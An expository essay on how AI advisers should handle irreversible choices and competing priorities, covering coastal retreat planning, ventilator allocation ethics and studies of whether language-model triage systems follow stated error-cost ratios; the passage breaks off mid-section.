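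In the paper's example, crossing the ice takes 10 steps if it holds. Half the time the agent falls through and loses all 50 steps of the episode, so crossing uses up 30 steps on average, while a detour uses 20. In another example, one of two doors is locked at random. Guessing takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked and then walking to the open one takes 12. For a planner that must fix all its actions in advance, the trip to the switch wastes two steps, because the plan can't change based on what the switch shows.

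Chowdhury and colleagues built a planner that samples several futures and lets later actions depend on what the agent observes. It had the highest average success rate of the planners they compared on nine navigation, reaching and manipulation tasks. Those tasks are very different from a council's decisions, but an adviser to a council could easily make the mistake of planning for one average rate of sea-level rise. It would then value staying on at −5 and find no gain from waiting. It needs to keep the slow and fast futures separate and allow the plan to differ between them.

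### When delay destroys the options

Waiting helps only if the news arrives while people can still act on it. Suppose the first clear sign that the sea is rising fast is a storm that does the damage the residents hoped to avoid. That sign comes too late to act on, so waiting is worth −3, the same as committing to stay, and leaving now is better at −2.

Ten years of measurements would also have to judge the sea's speed correctly more than 68% of the time for waiting to be better than leaving now. If the measurements were perfect but leaving became more expensive, waiting would stop being worthwhile once a later departure cost more than 28. An adviser should report break-even figures like these because a council can debate whether 68% is realistic more easily than it can debate a quasi-option value of 9.

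On real coasts, delay removes options. Haasnoot, Brown and colleagues (2019), in *Generic adaptation pathways for coastal archetypes under uncertain sea-level rise*, compared 13 measures on six types of coast and found that fewer remain available as the sea rises. They grouped the measures into three bands by how much sea-level rise each can handle: less than about 0.3 metres, 0.3 to 0.8 metres, and more than 0.8 metres, though the exact limits vary by place. The rise projected for the Outer Banks by 2050 exceeds the lowest band.

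Some measures fail for reasons other than engineering. At high sea levels, a city beach might need new sand almost continuously, which residents and tourists may not accept, and suitable sand may run out. Retreat is usually the last option, but it can also become unavailable. Planners have considered it for rural parts of the Thames Estuary, where a lack of space limits it.

Protection can also make later retreat harder. Haasnoot and colleagues describe the "levee effect", in which people and property gather behind a flood defence and then need a stronger one. If a town builds a sea wall to keep its options open, leaving may become more expensive every year.

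Large projects take so long that the deadline for a decision can come decades before the damage. Suppose a town's defences will fail after another 0.2 metres of sea-level rise, and replacing them takes 20 years. If the sea rises 5 millimetres a year, the defences will last 40 years, so the town can spend 20 years learning more before it starts. At 10 millimetres a year, they will last only 20 years, so the town has to start now, without time to learn more first.

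This is why Haasnoot and colleagues conclude that planning often has to start earlier than people expect. They worked with a projected sea-level rise of 0.26 to 0.98 metres by 2100. ICCI's *Without Emissions Cuts, A Real Risk of Extreme Sea-level Rise by 2100* (2026) summarises a newer paper that found governments may have to plan for at least 1 metre this century.

### When every choice is final

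The redwood example is simple because only logging is irreversible. The OECD points out that in climate policy, governments can't recover money spent on cutting emissions, and they can't undo the warming that happens while they wait. Sunstein therefore writes of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Option value alone can't settle such a case, so the adviser has to estimate how likely and how large the losses are on each side.

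The losses can also fall on different people. Keeping a patient on a ventilator for three more days may show whether he will recover, but someone else who needs the machine tonight goes without it. Sunstein warns that the burden of preserving flexibility may fall mostly on those least able to bear it. An adviser that recommends waiting should therefore state who bears the loss and how large it is.

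### Putting it into practice

Before calculating anything, an adviser can list what it would take to undo each action and until when, what might become impossible during a delay, and what the council could learn first. For a street like those in Buxton, the list might begin like this:

| Action | Undoing it | What waiting may rule out | What to learn first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey the beach monthly | Stop at any time | A record of this year's erosion | Nothing |
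| Reserve plots inland | Lose the deposit, until the purchase is final | The plots, if someone else buys them | How many owners would move |
| Add sand | The money is gone, and the sand lasts about five years | The time it would buy | How long earlier sand lasted |
| Move a house inland | Pay for another move, while the old plot still exists | The move, once the house is too damaged | How much beach the next winter removes |
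| Demolish a house | Impossible | Clearing it before it collapses | Whether the owner can move it |

When judging how hard an action is to undo, the adviser should include people's reluctance to undo it. Sunstein discusses a 1989 ruling in which Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that officials are less likely to abandon a project once it is built. Breyer saw this as a reason for courts to consider halting work until officials had properly studied its environmental effects. A council may be legally free to remove a sea wall after five years, but if new houses stand behind it by then, the adviser should treat the wall as permanent.

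Predicting what the council will learn is harder. Planners need what *Sea Level Rise Learning Scenarios for Adaptive Decision-Making Based on IPCC AR6* (2023) calls learning scenarios, which describe how the future will look from later dates as well as from today. Völz and Hinkel (2023), in *Climate learning scenarios for adaptation decision analyses*, reviewed the methods for producing them and concluded that most are not well grounded in climate science. An adviser that assumes ten years of data will settle the question will overvalue waiting. The adviser should name the measurement that would distinguish slow sea level rise from fast and estimate when the result will be clear. If it can't, it should give the council a second calculation that assumes nobody learns anything.

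Next, the council should deal with the options that are about to expire. *When to Commit and When to Defer* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the information gained by deferring the longer-lasting options is worth at least as much as the loss from delay, today's decision need only concern the options about to expire. Letting one of them lapse may be the right choice.

The researchers tested the rule on simulated stock ordering, where a cheap supplier stopped taking orders before an updated demand forecast arrived and an expensive one stayed open. An AI system that had to save its expensive orders until after the update performed better than one that could place them at any time. But when late orders carried a large enough surcharge, ordering early from the expensive supplier was sometimes best too. The size of the benefit won't carry over to the village, where mistakes are harder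 to recover from, but the council can still sort decisions by whether they can wait for new information. It should decide this month about inland plots that other buyers want, and can wait to demolish a house that is in no immediate danger.

Steps that are useful and reversible should come early. Haasnoot and colleagues give the example of London, where planners chose to raise existing defences in a way that lets them go higher later, and to build a new barrier only if the sea rises much further. Such plans, known as adaptive pathways, link each step to observed conditions. An AI adviser can preserve its own options by keeping the original measurements as well as its summaries, since a later question may need details the summaries left out. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (2026) applies Arrow and Fisher's idea to this choice. Under its rule, an agent should keep a route back to its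 sources if the expected value of using it outweighs the burden of maintaining it.

Flexibility can also become an excuse for delay. Sunstein notes that people sometimes do better by binding themselves in advance, as Ulysses did before he heard the Sirens. A council that waits ten years may face the same pressure to wait another ten, so it should decide in advance the date or water level at which it will stop waiting.

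### Losses that people refuse to trade

Some people will object to the whole calculation. They may feel that the loss of a village or a species cannot be scored as −30 and offset by a +20 elsewhere, and that nobody should risk such a loss to gain flexibility. Sunstein takes this view seriously, arguing that such things differ in kind from money and that anyone who saw a child or a species as equivalent to a sum of money would misunderstand what they are. One might conclude that governments should never take a step that risks losing something irreplaceable.

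That rule gives no guidance when every choice carries such a risk. Sunstein describes how an order to stop using a logging road, meant to protect a forest, could keep diseased trees from being removed and let the infection spread through national forests. On the eroding street, a ban on irreplaceable losses would forbid both staying, because people may die, and leaving, because the community would end. Calling something irreplaceable also doesn't make it infinitely valuable. Parents take some precautions to protect their children and decline others, without thinking that a child has a price.

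The objection does show that a single score leaves out too much. Along with the 6 for waiting and the −2 for leaving, the adviser should list the lives, homes and places that each plan puts at risk. A council may also set a firm limit, such as rejecting any plan that has people sleeping in a house that one storm could destroy. The adviser can then compare only the plans that meet the limit, and should say so if none does. It should also report how much expected value the council gives up by setting the limit, which is 8 units if the limit rules out staying for the decade. The council may reasonably decide that its residents' safety is worth more.

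## Setting priorities among what can still be saved

Suppose a hospital has two free ventilators and four patients who will die without one. An AI adviser forecasts each patient's chance of surviving on a ventilator and how many years of life a survivor would gain:

| Patient | Age | Chance of survival | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 40% | 45 |
| B | 70 | 80% | 12 |
| C | 50 | 60% | 25 |
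| D | 22 | 20% | 55 |

As with penicillin in 1943, ranking these patients requires a goal as well as medical facts. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel argue in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (2009) that appealing to "medical need" doesn't avoid the choice of a goal, because no medical criterion for allocation is free of values. People first have to decide what counts as a benefit, whether it matters who gets it, and which facts the adviser must ignore. Writing these decisions down as weights, rules or cost ratios gives the adviser explicit priorities to work from.

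### Lives, years and age

To save the most lives, the hospital should give the ventilators to B and C, who have the best chances. To gain the most years of life, it should multiply each patient's chance by the years at stake. This gives 18 years for A, 15 for C, 11 for D and 9.6 for B, so A and C get the ventilators. If the youngest go first, A and D get them. The hospital could also draw lots.

| Rule | Who gets a ventilator | Lives saved on average | Years gained on average |
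|---|---|---|---|
| Most lives | B and C | 1.4 | 24.6 |
| Most life-years | A and C | 1.0 | 33.0 |
| Youngest first | A and D | 0.6 | 29.0 |
| Lottery | Any two | 1.0 | 26.8 |

Every patient gets priority under at least one rule. Drawing lots saves more lives than treating the youngest first, and gains more years of life than the rule that saves the most lives.

The case for saving the most lives is that every life is valuable, so nobody has to judge whose is worth more. But the rule ignores how long people have lived and how long they could still live. Persad and colleagues ask whether to save one 20-year-old who would live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who would live 10 more years each. Choosing the three 70-year-olds would save two more lives but 30 fewer years of life.

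Counting the years of life saved is appealing because a longer life is usually better than a shorter one. But a total doesn't show who gets the years, and the rule disadvantages people whose disability or poverty shortens their lives. Some versions also adjust for quality of life. On one British measure, ten years with moderately impaired mobility count as 8.5 healthy years. Persad and colleagues object that someone who has adapted to a wheelchair may value another year as much as anyone else does.

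Many people think the worst-off should go first, but they disagree about who the worst-off are. Emergency rooms treat the sickest first, but that rule can't rank these four patients, since all will die without a ventilator. Persad and colleagues reject it for lasting shortages because it ignores how much treatment would help, and because someone whose disease worsens slowly may never get a turn. It also encourages cheating, and some transplant centres misrepresented how ill their patients were to get them organs.

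If the worst-off are those who have had the least life, the youngest should have priority. Persad and colleagues reply to the charge of ageism that everyone ages, so a rule that favours 25-year-olds over 65-year-olds favours each person at some stage. This argument works better for a permanent rule than for one introduced in a sudden pandemic, because B, now 70, never had that priority at 25. Strictly applied, the rule would also put a two-month-old ahead of a 20-year-old, who already has plans and a developed personality. Persad and colleagues therefore propose a "complete lives system" that gives the highest priority to people aged roughly 15 to 40.

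### Giving everyone a chance

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, questions whether we should count lives at all when deciding whom to save. He imagines having a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who need a fifth each. With no special tie to any of the six, he would flip a coin, giving each a 50% chance, and he would do the same with fifty people against one. Most people would save the five because five deaths seem worse than one, but Taurek asks for whom they are worse. None of the five would lose more by dying than David would, and their deaths don't add up to a loss that anyone suffers, just as many mild headaches don't add up to anyone's migraine. He also argues that David could keep the drug if he owned it, and that a third party may take David's side.

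Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examines the inference from what David may choose to what a third party may choose. If a man may save his own arm instead of a stranger's life, the same reasoning would allow a bystander to save the man's arm and let the stranger die. Taurek accepts this, but the bystander wouldn't lose an arm by saving the stranger, which seems a good reason to expect more of them.

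Another objection is that people who don't yet know which of the six they will be have a five in six chance of living if the policy is to save the five, but only one in two if it is to toss a coin. This argument is strong in the case of a public hospital, which can set its policy before anyone falls ill. Giving everyone a chance may still matter when the numbers are close. *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities* argues that numbers count, but that the value of tossing a coin can outweigh a small difference, such as that between a million people and a million and one.

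With real patients, it is also unclear whether to equalize the chance of treatment or the chance of survival. Bradley describes the principle behind Taurek's coin as giving each person the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can have too. Taurek's drug always works, so an equal chance of getting it is an equal chance of surviving. In a simple lottery for the ventilators, each patient has a 50% chance of getting one, but B has a 40% chance of surviving and D only 10%. To give all four the same chance of survival, about 19%, the hospital would have to give D a ventilator 96% of the time and B only 24%. It would then save fewer than 0.8 lives on average.

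The American Thoracic Society has defended first come, first served as a natural lottery. It also spares doctors from taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. Persad and colleagues reject it because it favours people who are wealthy, well informed and able to travel quickly. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* adds that it penalises people who fall ill late in an epidemic, perhaps because they followed the distancing rules. An adviser that uses arrival time only to break ties will still reproduce some of this unfairness.

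Now suppose D is a nurse who caught the infection at work. Reciprocity would favour D as a reward for taking that risk. People may also want to save a nurse who could help others, but that reason is weak if D faces weeks on a ventilator and has a 20% chance of survival. Persad and colleagues would limit reciprocity to irreplaceable people who have made serious sacrifices, such as past organ donors. Judging what people have contributed can be intrusive and biased. In the 1960s, Seattle's policy for allocating dialysis favoured parents and churchgoers, and critics said it disadvantaged nonconformists.

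### Combining principles

Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough. Their complete lives system combines youth, prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and, in public health emergencies, usefulness to others. They call it a framework, not an algorithm. It would probably give one ventilator to A, but it doesn't settle whether the other should go to C, who is more likely to survive, or D, who has lived fewer years. A developer would need more precise instructions.

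One approach is to give each principle a weight and add up the points, as the US organ system has done. The weights are easy to change, but a weight has no clear meaning until someone specifies the range it covers. Suppose the hospital gives equal weight to the chance of survival and the years gained, and scores each out of 100. If a 100% chance of survival and 60 years of life each earn 100 points, A and D come first. A cautious programmer might set the top of the years scale at 120, about the longest human life on record, so that no patient can exceed it. B and C would then come first, even though the weights are still equal.

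| Patient | Average score, 60-year scale | Average score, 120-year scale |
|---|---|---|
| A | 57.5 | 38.8 |
| B | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| C | 50.8 | 40.4 |
| D | 55.8 | 32.9 |

The longer scale halves the value of each year. On the 60-year scale, 10 percentage points of survival are worth 6 years of life, and on the 120-year scale they are worth 12.

It is even riskier to set the scales by whoever is waiting, so that the lowest value in the group scores 0 and the highest 100. A then comes first of the four, with 55 points. If an eight-year-old arrives with a 50% chance and 75 years to gain, A drops to 43 points and falls behind both B and C, although nothing about A, B or C has changed.

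Asking people how important survival is compared with years gained will therefore produce numbers without a fixed meaning. In swing weighting, people instead compare specific changes, such as a rise in the chance of survival from 20% to 80% against a rise in years gained from 12 to 55. The scores also don't have to be added. When they are, D gets 92 points on the 60-year scale for gaining 55 years, despite having only a one in five chance of living to enjoy them. Multiplying the chance of survival by the years gained, as the life-years rule does, puts D third.

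Another approach is strict order, which uses a second principle only to break ties in the first. *Public perspectives on COVID-19 triage protocols for access to critical care* (Bouthillier, Farmer and colleagues, 2024) describes Quebec's pandemic protocol, which put prognosis first and used life stage, frontline health work and random selection to break ties. With strict order, a trivial difference on the first principle can outweigh a huge difference on the second. If chance of survival comes first, a patient with a 61% chance and one year to gain goes ahead of someone with a 60% chance and 50 years to gain.

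Treating similar chances as ties helps, but it can make ranking impossible. Suppose chances within 10 percentage points of each other count as tied, and the younger patient goes first in a tie. Three patients aged 60, 50 and 40 have chances of 60%, 52% and 44%. The 50-year-old goes ahead of the 60-year-old, and the 40-year-old goes ahead of the 50-year-old. But the 60-year-old goes ahead of the 40-year-old, because their chances differ by 16 points. Grouping chances into fixed bands avoids this circle, though a one-point difference can still decide who goes first if it falls across the edge of a band.

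A minimum guarantee protects people who would never be treated under the other rules. Persad and colleagues suggest that a lottery could ensure that nobody is seen as beyond saving. The hospital could give B one ventilator and draw lots among the others for the second. This would save 1.2 lives on average instead of 1.4, and everyone would have at least a one in three chance of a ventilator. But the guarantee would do little for D, whose chance of living would be less than 7%.

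### Goods without an exchange rate

Weights don't work for things people refuse to trade, such as a homeland, a species or family graves. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, call a value sacred when a community treats it as infinitely important and refuses to compare it with ordinary goods. They distinguish taboo trade-offs, which set a sacred value against something like money, from tragic trade-offs, which set one sacred value against another.

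In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director. In the taboo version, he could spend $1 million to save Johnny, a five-year-old who needed a liver transplant, or spend it on other hospital needs. In the tragic version, he had one liver and had to choose which of two dying boys would get it. The researchers varied how long he took to decide and what he chose, and measured readers' outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

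When the director quickly chose Johnny over the money, outrage averaged 1.5. It averaged 3.4 when he made the same choice after long thought, and 5.7 when he thought for a long time and chose the money. In the tragic version, long thought reduced outrage, which averaged 3.2 after a slow decision and 4.4 after a quick one.

An adviser that weighs a burial ground against a sum of money may offend people even if it recommends saving the burial ground. Showing what else the money would pay for can help. If $1 million would pay for nurses who keep other patients alive, the choice is between the burial ground and those patients' lives, and the adviser should say so. If the money would pay for a new lobby, calling the choice tragic would be manipulative.

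Tetlock and colleagues note that people who refuse a trade because they place infinite value on something may still make choices that contradict that claim. Taboos also differ between groups. In another of their experiments, selling things like votes and body organs outraged liberal, conservative and socialist students but barely bothered libertarians. Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin (2007), in *What's bad is easy*, try to separate choices that are truly taboo from those that are merely difficult or confusing. Anyone collecting priorities for an adviser needs to make the same distinction, because a clearer question helps people who are confused, but those who find the question offensive need a different method.

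Philosophers also disagree about whether an exchange rate always exists. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains that incommensurable things "lack a common measure", although philosophers use the word for several related ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two options may be incommensurable when neither seems better than the other and they don't seem equally good.

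Suppose a council can afford to protect an old cemetery or the only local beach where a rare turtle nests, but not both, and the councillors can't say which is better. If making the cemetery $1,000 cheaper to protect doesn't settle the matter, the two options were not exactly equal, because any small advantage should decide between equal options.

A sceptic could reply that the councillors are just unsure of their own values, which is hard to rule out. The sceptic could also say that whatever they choose will reveal an exchange rate, but choosing the cemetery once doesn't commit the council to giving up every turtle beach for any cemetery. The lack of an exchange rate doesn't make the choice arbitrary either. Hsieh (2007) argues in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?* that people can be justified in choosing between incomparable alternatives.

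An adviser can still help a council choose between plans without an exchange rate between graves and nests. Suppose three plans cost the same. One protects 300 graves and 20 nests, another 300 graves and 12 nests, and a third 120 graves and 45 nests. The adviser can discard the second plan, because the first protects just as many graves and more nests. It can then tell the council that the remaining choice is between saving 180 more graves and saving 25 more nests, without converting either into money. It can also look for a plan that avoids the conflict, perhaps by asking whether some families would agree to move their relatives' graves. If the conflict remains, the council should decide and give its reasons. The adviser shouldn't use that decision to set an exchange rate for the next cemetery.

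### Whose priorities?

Expert panels can set priorities quickly. In *Priorities Towards Fair Allocation of Ventilators During COVID-19 Pandemic*, a panel favoured younger patients, healthcare workers and mothers of children under five. Experts know what treatment can achieve, but that gives them no special authority to decide whether a mother should be treated before someone without children. A model matched to an individual medic's choices has the same weakness.

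Surveys reach more people and can show where experts and the public disagree. In *The Fair Allocation of Scarce Medical Resources*, a Jordanian survey, 55% of lay people but 33% of physicians chose "sickest first" as the most important principle for allocating organs. Of all respondents, 1.3% chose random selection. But a survey answer may not show whether someone has considered that the sickest patients often benefit least.

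Deliberation gives people time to learn about the problem and hear objections. The National Academies' *Engaging the Public in Critical Disaster Planning and Decision Making* (2013) says that citizens may lack the expertise to judge technical matters such as organ-failure scores, but are "very capable" of deliberating on the values behind a policy.

Bouthillier and colleagues organised an online deliberation in Quebec and Ontario in 2022. They chose 60 people from a polling firm's members, and 47 took part. The people chosen had varied backgrounds, and none worked in healthcare. On the first day, experts explained triage rules and the ethical disputes about them. A week later, the participants spent a morning discussing how to allocate intensive care in an extreme pandemic.

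At first, participants called for more health spending instead of deciding who should get a bed. One suggested leaving the choice to AI to reduce bias, although an AI system would still need to be given priorities. The researchers had to insist that no more beds were available. Most participants then supported giving priority to the patients most likely to survive, but wanted to correct the unfair effects on disadvantaged groups. They disagreed about whether people who had refused vaccination should have lower priority. Most who accepted a lottery wanted it only as a last resort.

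Calderon Ramirez et al. (2024) report how the same group would break ties between patients with similar prospects. Participants favoured people with more stages of life ahead of them and were least willing to consider a person's social value. According to *Assessing the Quality of an Online Democratic Deliberation* (2024), about four in five said they had changed their minds about at least one of the criteria or values, so a survey on the first morning might have given different results.

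The deliberation supports a general principle, but it doesn't establish how much weight an adviser should give to fairness. The group was also small, and none of the 20 Quebec participants reported a functional limitation, even though disabled people had taken legal action over triage rules.

People elsewhere may also reach different conclusions. For *Should age matter in COVID-19 triage?* (2021), Kuylen, Kim and colleagues held four workshops with 22 Londoners. The participants also preferred saving lives to saving life-years, but they firmly rejected the idea that younger people should have priority because they have lived less. The questions may explain part of the difference, since the Canadians were judging age as a tie-breaker and the Londoners were judging it as a main principle.

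For *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters*, Biddison, Gwon and colleagues (2018) held 15 forums with 324 people in Maryland. Participants wanted to consider both short-term and long-term survival, but they were more uneasy about taking a ventilator from one patient to give to another than the experts who write guidance were. When Schoch-Spana, Brunson and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise in Central Texas for *Influence of Community and Culture in the Ethical Allocation*, participants talked more about family. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that one community's priorities will suit another.

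The people who stand to lose something need a say, especially about what counts as a loss. Outsiders may not know which graves matter most to a village, or what moving them would mean. But property owners also have a reason to favour their own street, so a wider public should help decide how to share limited money between places, including whether poorer households get extra weight in buyouts.

Whoever sets the priorities should see how they would affect particular people before adopting them. The principle most of the Canadians supported would give the ventilators to B and C and turn away both patients under 40. If participants object to this result, they care about something besides saving the most lives, and a facilitator can ask how much they would give up for it. For example, treating A instead of B would save 0.4 fewer lives on average but gain 8.4 more years.

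## Making an AI adviser follow the stated priorities

Suppose a hospital decides that missing an emergency is ten times as bad as sending someone to the emergency department unnecessarily. Its AI adviser then has to apply that ratio to every patient. A language model given no ratio still recommends action above some level of risk, so its advice contains a trade-off that nobody chose. Researchers can estimate that trade-off from the model's answers and try to change it.

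### A trade-off nobody stated

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that suggests how urgently people should see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians. Each case had 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. For each version, the service had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

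Doctors had classed four of the cases as clear emergencies, all involving either a severe asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 33 of the 64 versions of these cases (52%), telling patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In an extra test on textbook emergencies such as stroke, it under-triaged none.

The service's responses often mentioned the danger in the cases it got wrong. In one asthma case, its response noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but argued that this did not prove immediate respiratory failure. In borderline cases where doctors would have accepted either of the two most urgent levels, the service chose the less urgent one 73% of the time. These results suggest that it had the relevant medical knowledge but required a lot of evidence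 before recommending hospital.

### Recovering the cost ratio

In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) used the same cases to separate models' probability estimates from how they weigh errors. They tested six models: GPT-5.4 and GPT-5-mini from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 from Anthropic, and V4 Pro and V4 Flash from DeepSeek. They ran each at three levels of reasoning, for 18 configurations in total. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a yes-or-no answer on whether the patient should go to the emergency department.

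Comparing the two sets of answers reveals the model's threshold. If a model recommends a visit for almost everyone whose probability of an emergency it puts above 20%, and for almost nobody below that, it acts as though a missed emergency were four times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Real decisions don't split so cleanly, so Yamin and colleagues fitted a statistical curve to find the ratio that best explained them. The resulting rule generally reproduced 80% to 100% of a model's decisions.

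The models were good at telling emergencies from other cases. In the main analysis, which left out borderline cases, the four models the paper compares most closely had AUCs of 0.95 to 0.99. When the researchers added textbook cases and counted borderline ones as emergencies, all 18 configurations had AUCs between 0.86 and 0.94.

ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the clear emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital. With no stated priorities, the other models in the main comparison caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and sent 12% to 28% of the other patients. Over the 576 cases, a model with the worst of those figures (94% and 28%) would miss about 4 emergencies and cause about 143 unnecessary visits, compared with 33 and 51 for ChatGPT Health. That is about three extra visits for each extra emergency caught, which most hospitals would probably accept. But one in nine of these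 cases was an emergency. If only one in a hundred were, there would be about 39 extra visits for each extra emergency caught.

GPT-5-mini was reportedly the model behind ChatGPT Health. When Yamin and colleagues told it that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary visits. A change of priorities alone would have led to some extra unnecessary visits, so the model's priorities can't fully explain its original behaviour. ChatGPT Health also caught fewer emergencies than it could have caught, at the same rate of false alarms, by using GPT-5-mini's probability estimates. The researchers suggest that the service may not have consistently applied any single ratio between the two harms. They could not check, because that version is no longer available and OpenAI has not published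 its instructions.

The models' default ratios ranged from moderately to strongly cautious and changed with the level of reasoning. A hospital that switches to a newer model, or lowers the reasoning level to save money, may therefore change its triage policy without noticing.

### Stating the ratio in the prompt

Yamin and colleagues then gave each configuration seven ratios in plain language, from 1:100 (an unnecessary visit is 100 times as bad as a missed emergency) to 100:1 (the reverse), and worked out the ratio it actually applied.

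| Configuration | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, at every level of reasoning | Followed it closely |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and both DeepSeek models, with little or no reasoning | Hardly changed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, at every level | Moved in the right direction, but not far enough |

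The Claude models' dampened response was most noticeable at extreme ratios, which matter a great deal when a loss is irreversible. Suppose a hospital sets a ratio of 100:1 because it wants to see anyone with at least a 1% chance of an emergency. If the model behaves as though the ratio were 20:1, its threshold is nearly 5%, and it will tell a patient with a 3% chance to stay at home, even though the hospital's policy is to see that patient.

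Stating the threshold itself ("at least 0.09") instead of the ratio gave similar results, so the models that responded weakly were probably not just getting the arithmetic wrong. Developers can find this problem only by testing several ratios, because a model tested at one ratio may happen to match the hospital's wishes there and ignore every other instruction.

### The format of the answer

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) criticise the 52% figure because it comes from only four cases and 28 of the 33 errors were on asthma. A doctor who checked their study did not agree that the asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to the emergency department.

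They gave the original cases to six other models in several formats. On the four emergencies, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt, which required one of four letters as the answer. When the cases were rewritten in a patient's words, the models under-triaged 50% of the time when answering in ordinary prose and 21% when answering with a single letter. Every prose answer that counted as an error recommended getting care soon. Many also included conditional plans, which the scoring didn't allow for, such as going to the emergency department if a home blood test came back high.

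An earlier experiment in the same paper found that forcing models to choose a letter made them less safe. On a different asthma case, three of five models chose the emergency department in at most 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but in every run when they could answer freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also acknowledge that their design can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how judges scored it.

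The criticism weakens the 52% as an estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails real users, but the critics never tested the service, so they haven't shown that it is safe. Newer models still miss emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that, in respiratory cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%, with 50 responses from each. Yamin and colleagues recovered their ratios from yes-or-no answers, so the ratios may not hold for an adviser that writes paragraphs. Developers should measure the ratio in the format that staff will see.

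### Applying the threshold outside the model

A model can follow its instructions perfectly and still give the wrong advice if its probabilities are wrong. Yamin and colleagues found that most of the models ranked patients well but were poorly calibrated, meaning their probabilities did not match how often patients needed emergency care.

Suppose a model reports only a third of the true risk. A ratio of 10:1 implies a threshold of about 9%. A patient whose true risk is 20% gets a reported risk of about 7%, which is below the threshold. The model applies the rule correctly, but because the reported risk is too low, it advises the patient to stay at home.

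The hospital can solve this by asking the model only for a probability and having ordinary software make the decision using a fixed cut-off. To set the cut-off, the hospital compares the model's past probabilities with cases its own clinicians have reviewed, and finds the value that gives the lowest total of errors, weighted by the chosen ratio. Here the cut-off would be a reported 3%, because patients given that figure have an actual risk of about 9%. The model's probabilities remain wrong, but the decisions improve as long as it ranks patients correctly.

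Confidence stated in words is a poor substitute for a number that staff can check in this way. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) asked chatbots to rate their confidence. They rated it high in 95.6% of 1,665 answers, including all 23 that under-triaged an emergency.

Staff can also read an external threshold, change it when beds run short and be certain that the software applies it. The main drawback is that it needs good local data. A sample of 200 reviewed cases might contain only 20 emergencies, so catching one more or one fewer would change the measured share caught by five percentage points. The threshold also goes out of date when the patients or the model change. Where doctors have already withdrawn care from patients with poor forecasts, nobody can tell from the outcomes who would have lived if care had continued.

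Prompting needs no reviewed cases and can handle priorities that are hard to reduce to a number. But when a decision depends on one probability, the external threshold is better once a hospital has enough data. A similar approach suits rankings. For the four patients and two ventilators, a model could estimate each patient's chance of survival and years gained, and a line of code could multiply them. If the hospital had chosen to save the most years of life, patients A and C would get the ventilators every time, however anyone worded the question.

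### Matching an adviser to a medic

A hospital can state one policy for everyone, but the In the Moment programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds systems that decide as a particular medic would when experts disagree about the right answer. Developers call the tendencies that the systems match "attributes".

Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 triage scenarios for *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, covering six attributes: following protocol, fairness, avoiding risk, continuing to treat one's current patient, moral desert and utilitarianism. Fairness meant not valuing anyone more because of their group, identity or past actions. Moral desert meant favouring patients with more moral merit, such as someone hurt while helping others. Each scenario offered choices that reflected a high or low level of an attribute.

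The researchers described the attribute in the prompt and told the model which level to aim for. They also sampled five answers aimed at the high level and five aimed at the low level, and counted each answer aimed at the wrong level as a vote against the option it chose. With both methods, Llama 2 13B matched the high targets 83% of the time and the low targets 86%. Without them it scored about 50% on each, which a model can do while ignoring the target, since its answers will usually match one of the two levels by default. The same methods barely helped another small model, Falcon 7B.

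*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for comparing such systems side by side. With prompting alone, four newer language models averaged 66% to 75% on the same scenarios. Kaleido-XXL, a model that scores how values apply to a choice, had the highest average at 83%, but scored only 50% on fairness. A high average can therefore hide a poor score on the attribute that matters most to the people affected.

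In one ALIGN scenario, a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. The ordinary model chose to treat the thief first. When the researchers set moral desert to high, the model chose the other person because of their greater "moral merit".

Stating an attribute seems to work better than relying on a model to infer it from examples. In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) had three models choose between pairs of patients and compared their choices with his own, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. After he showed them 100 of his decisions, GPT-4o rose from 0.17 to 0.26, but Gemini Advanced fell from 0.23 to 0.14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.17 to 0.05. Newer models may learn more from examples, but a developer shouldn't assume that more examples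 always help.

### Trust and delegation among medics

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report results from 64 military medical staff, most of them combat medics. They measured four attributes:

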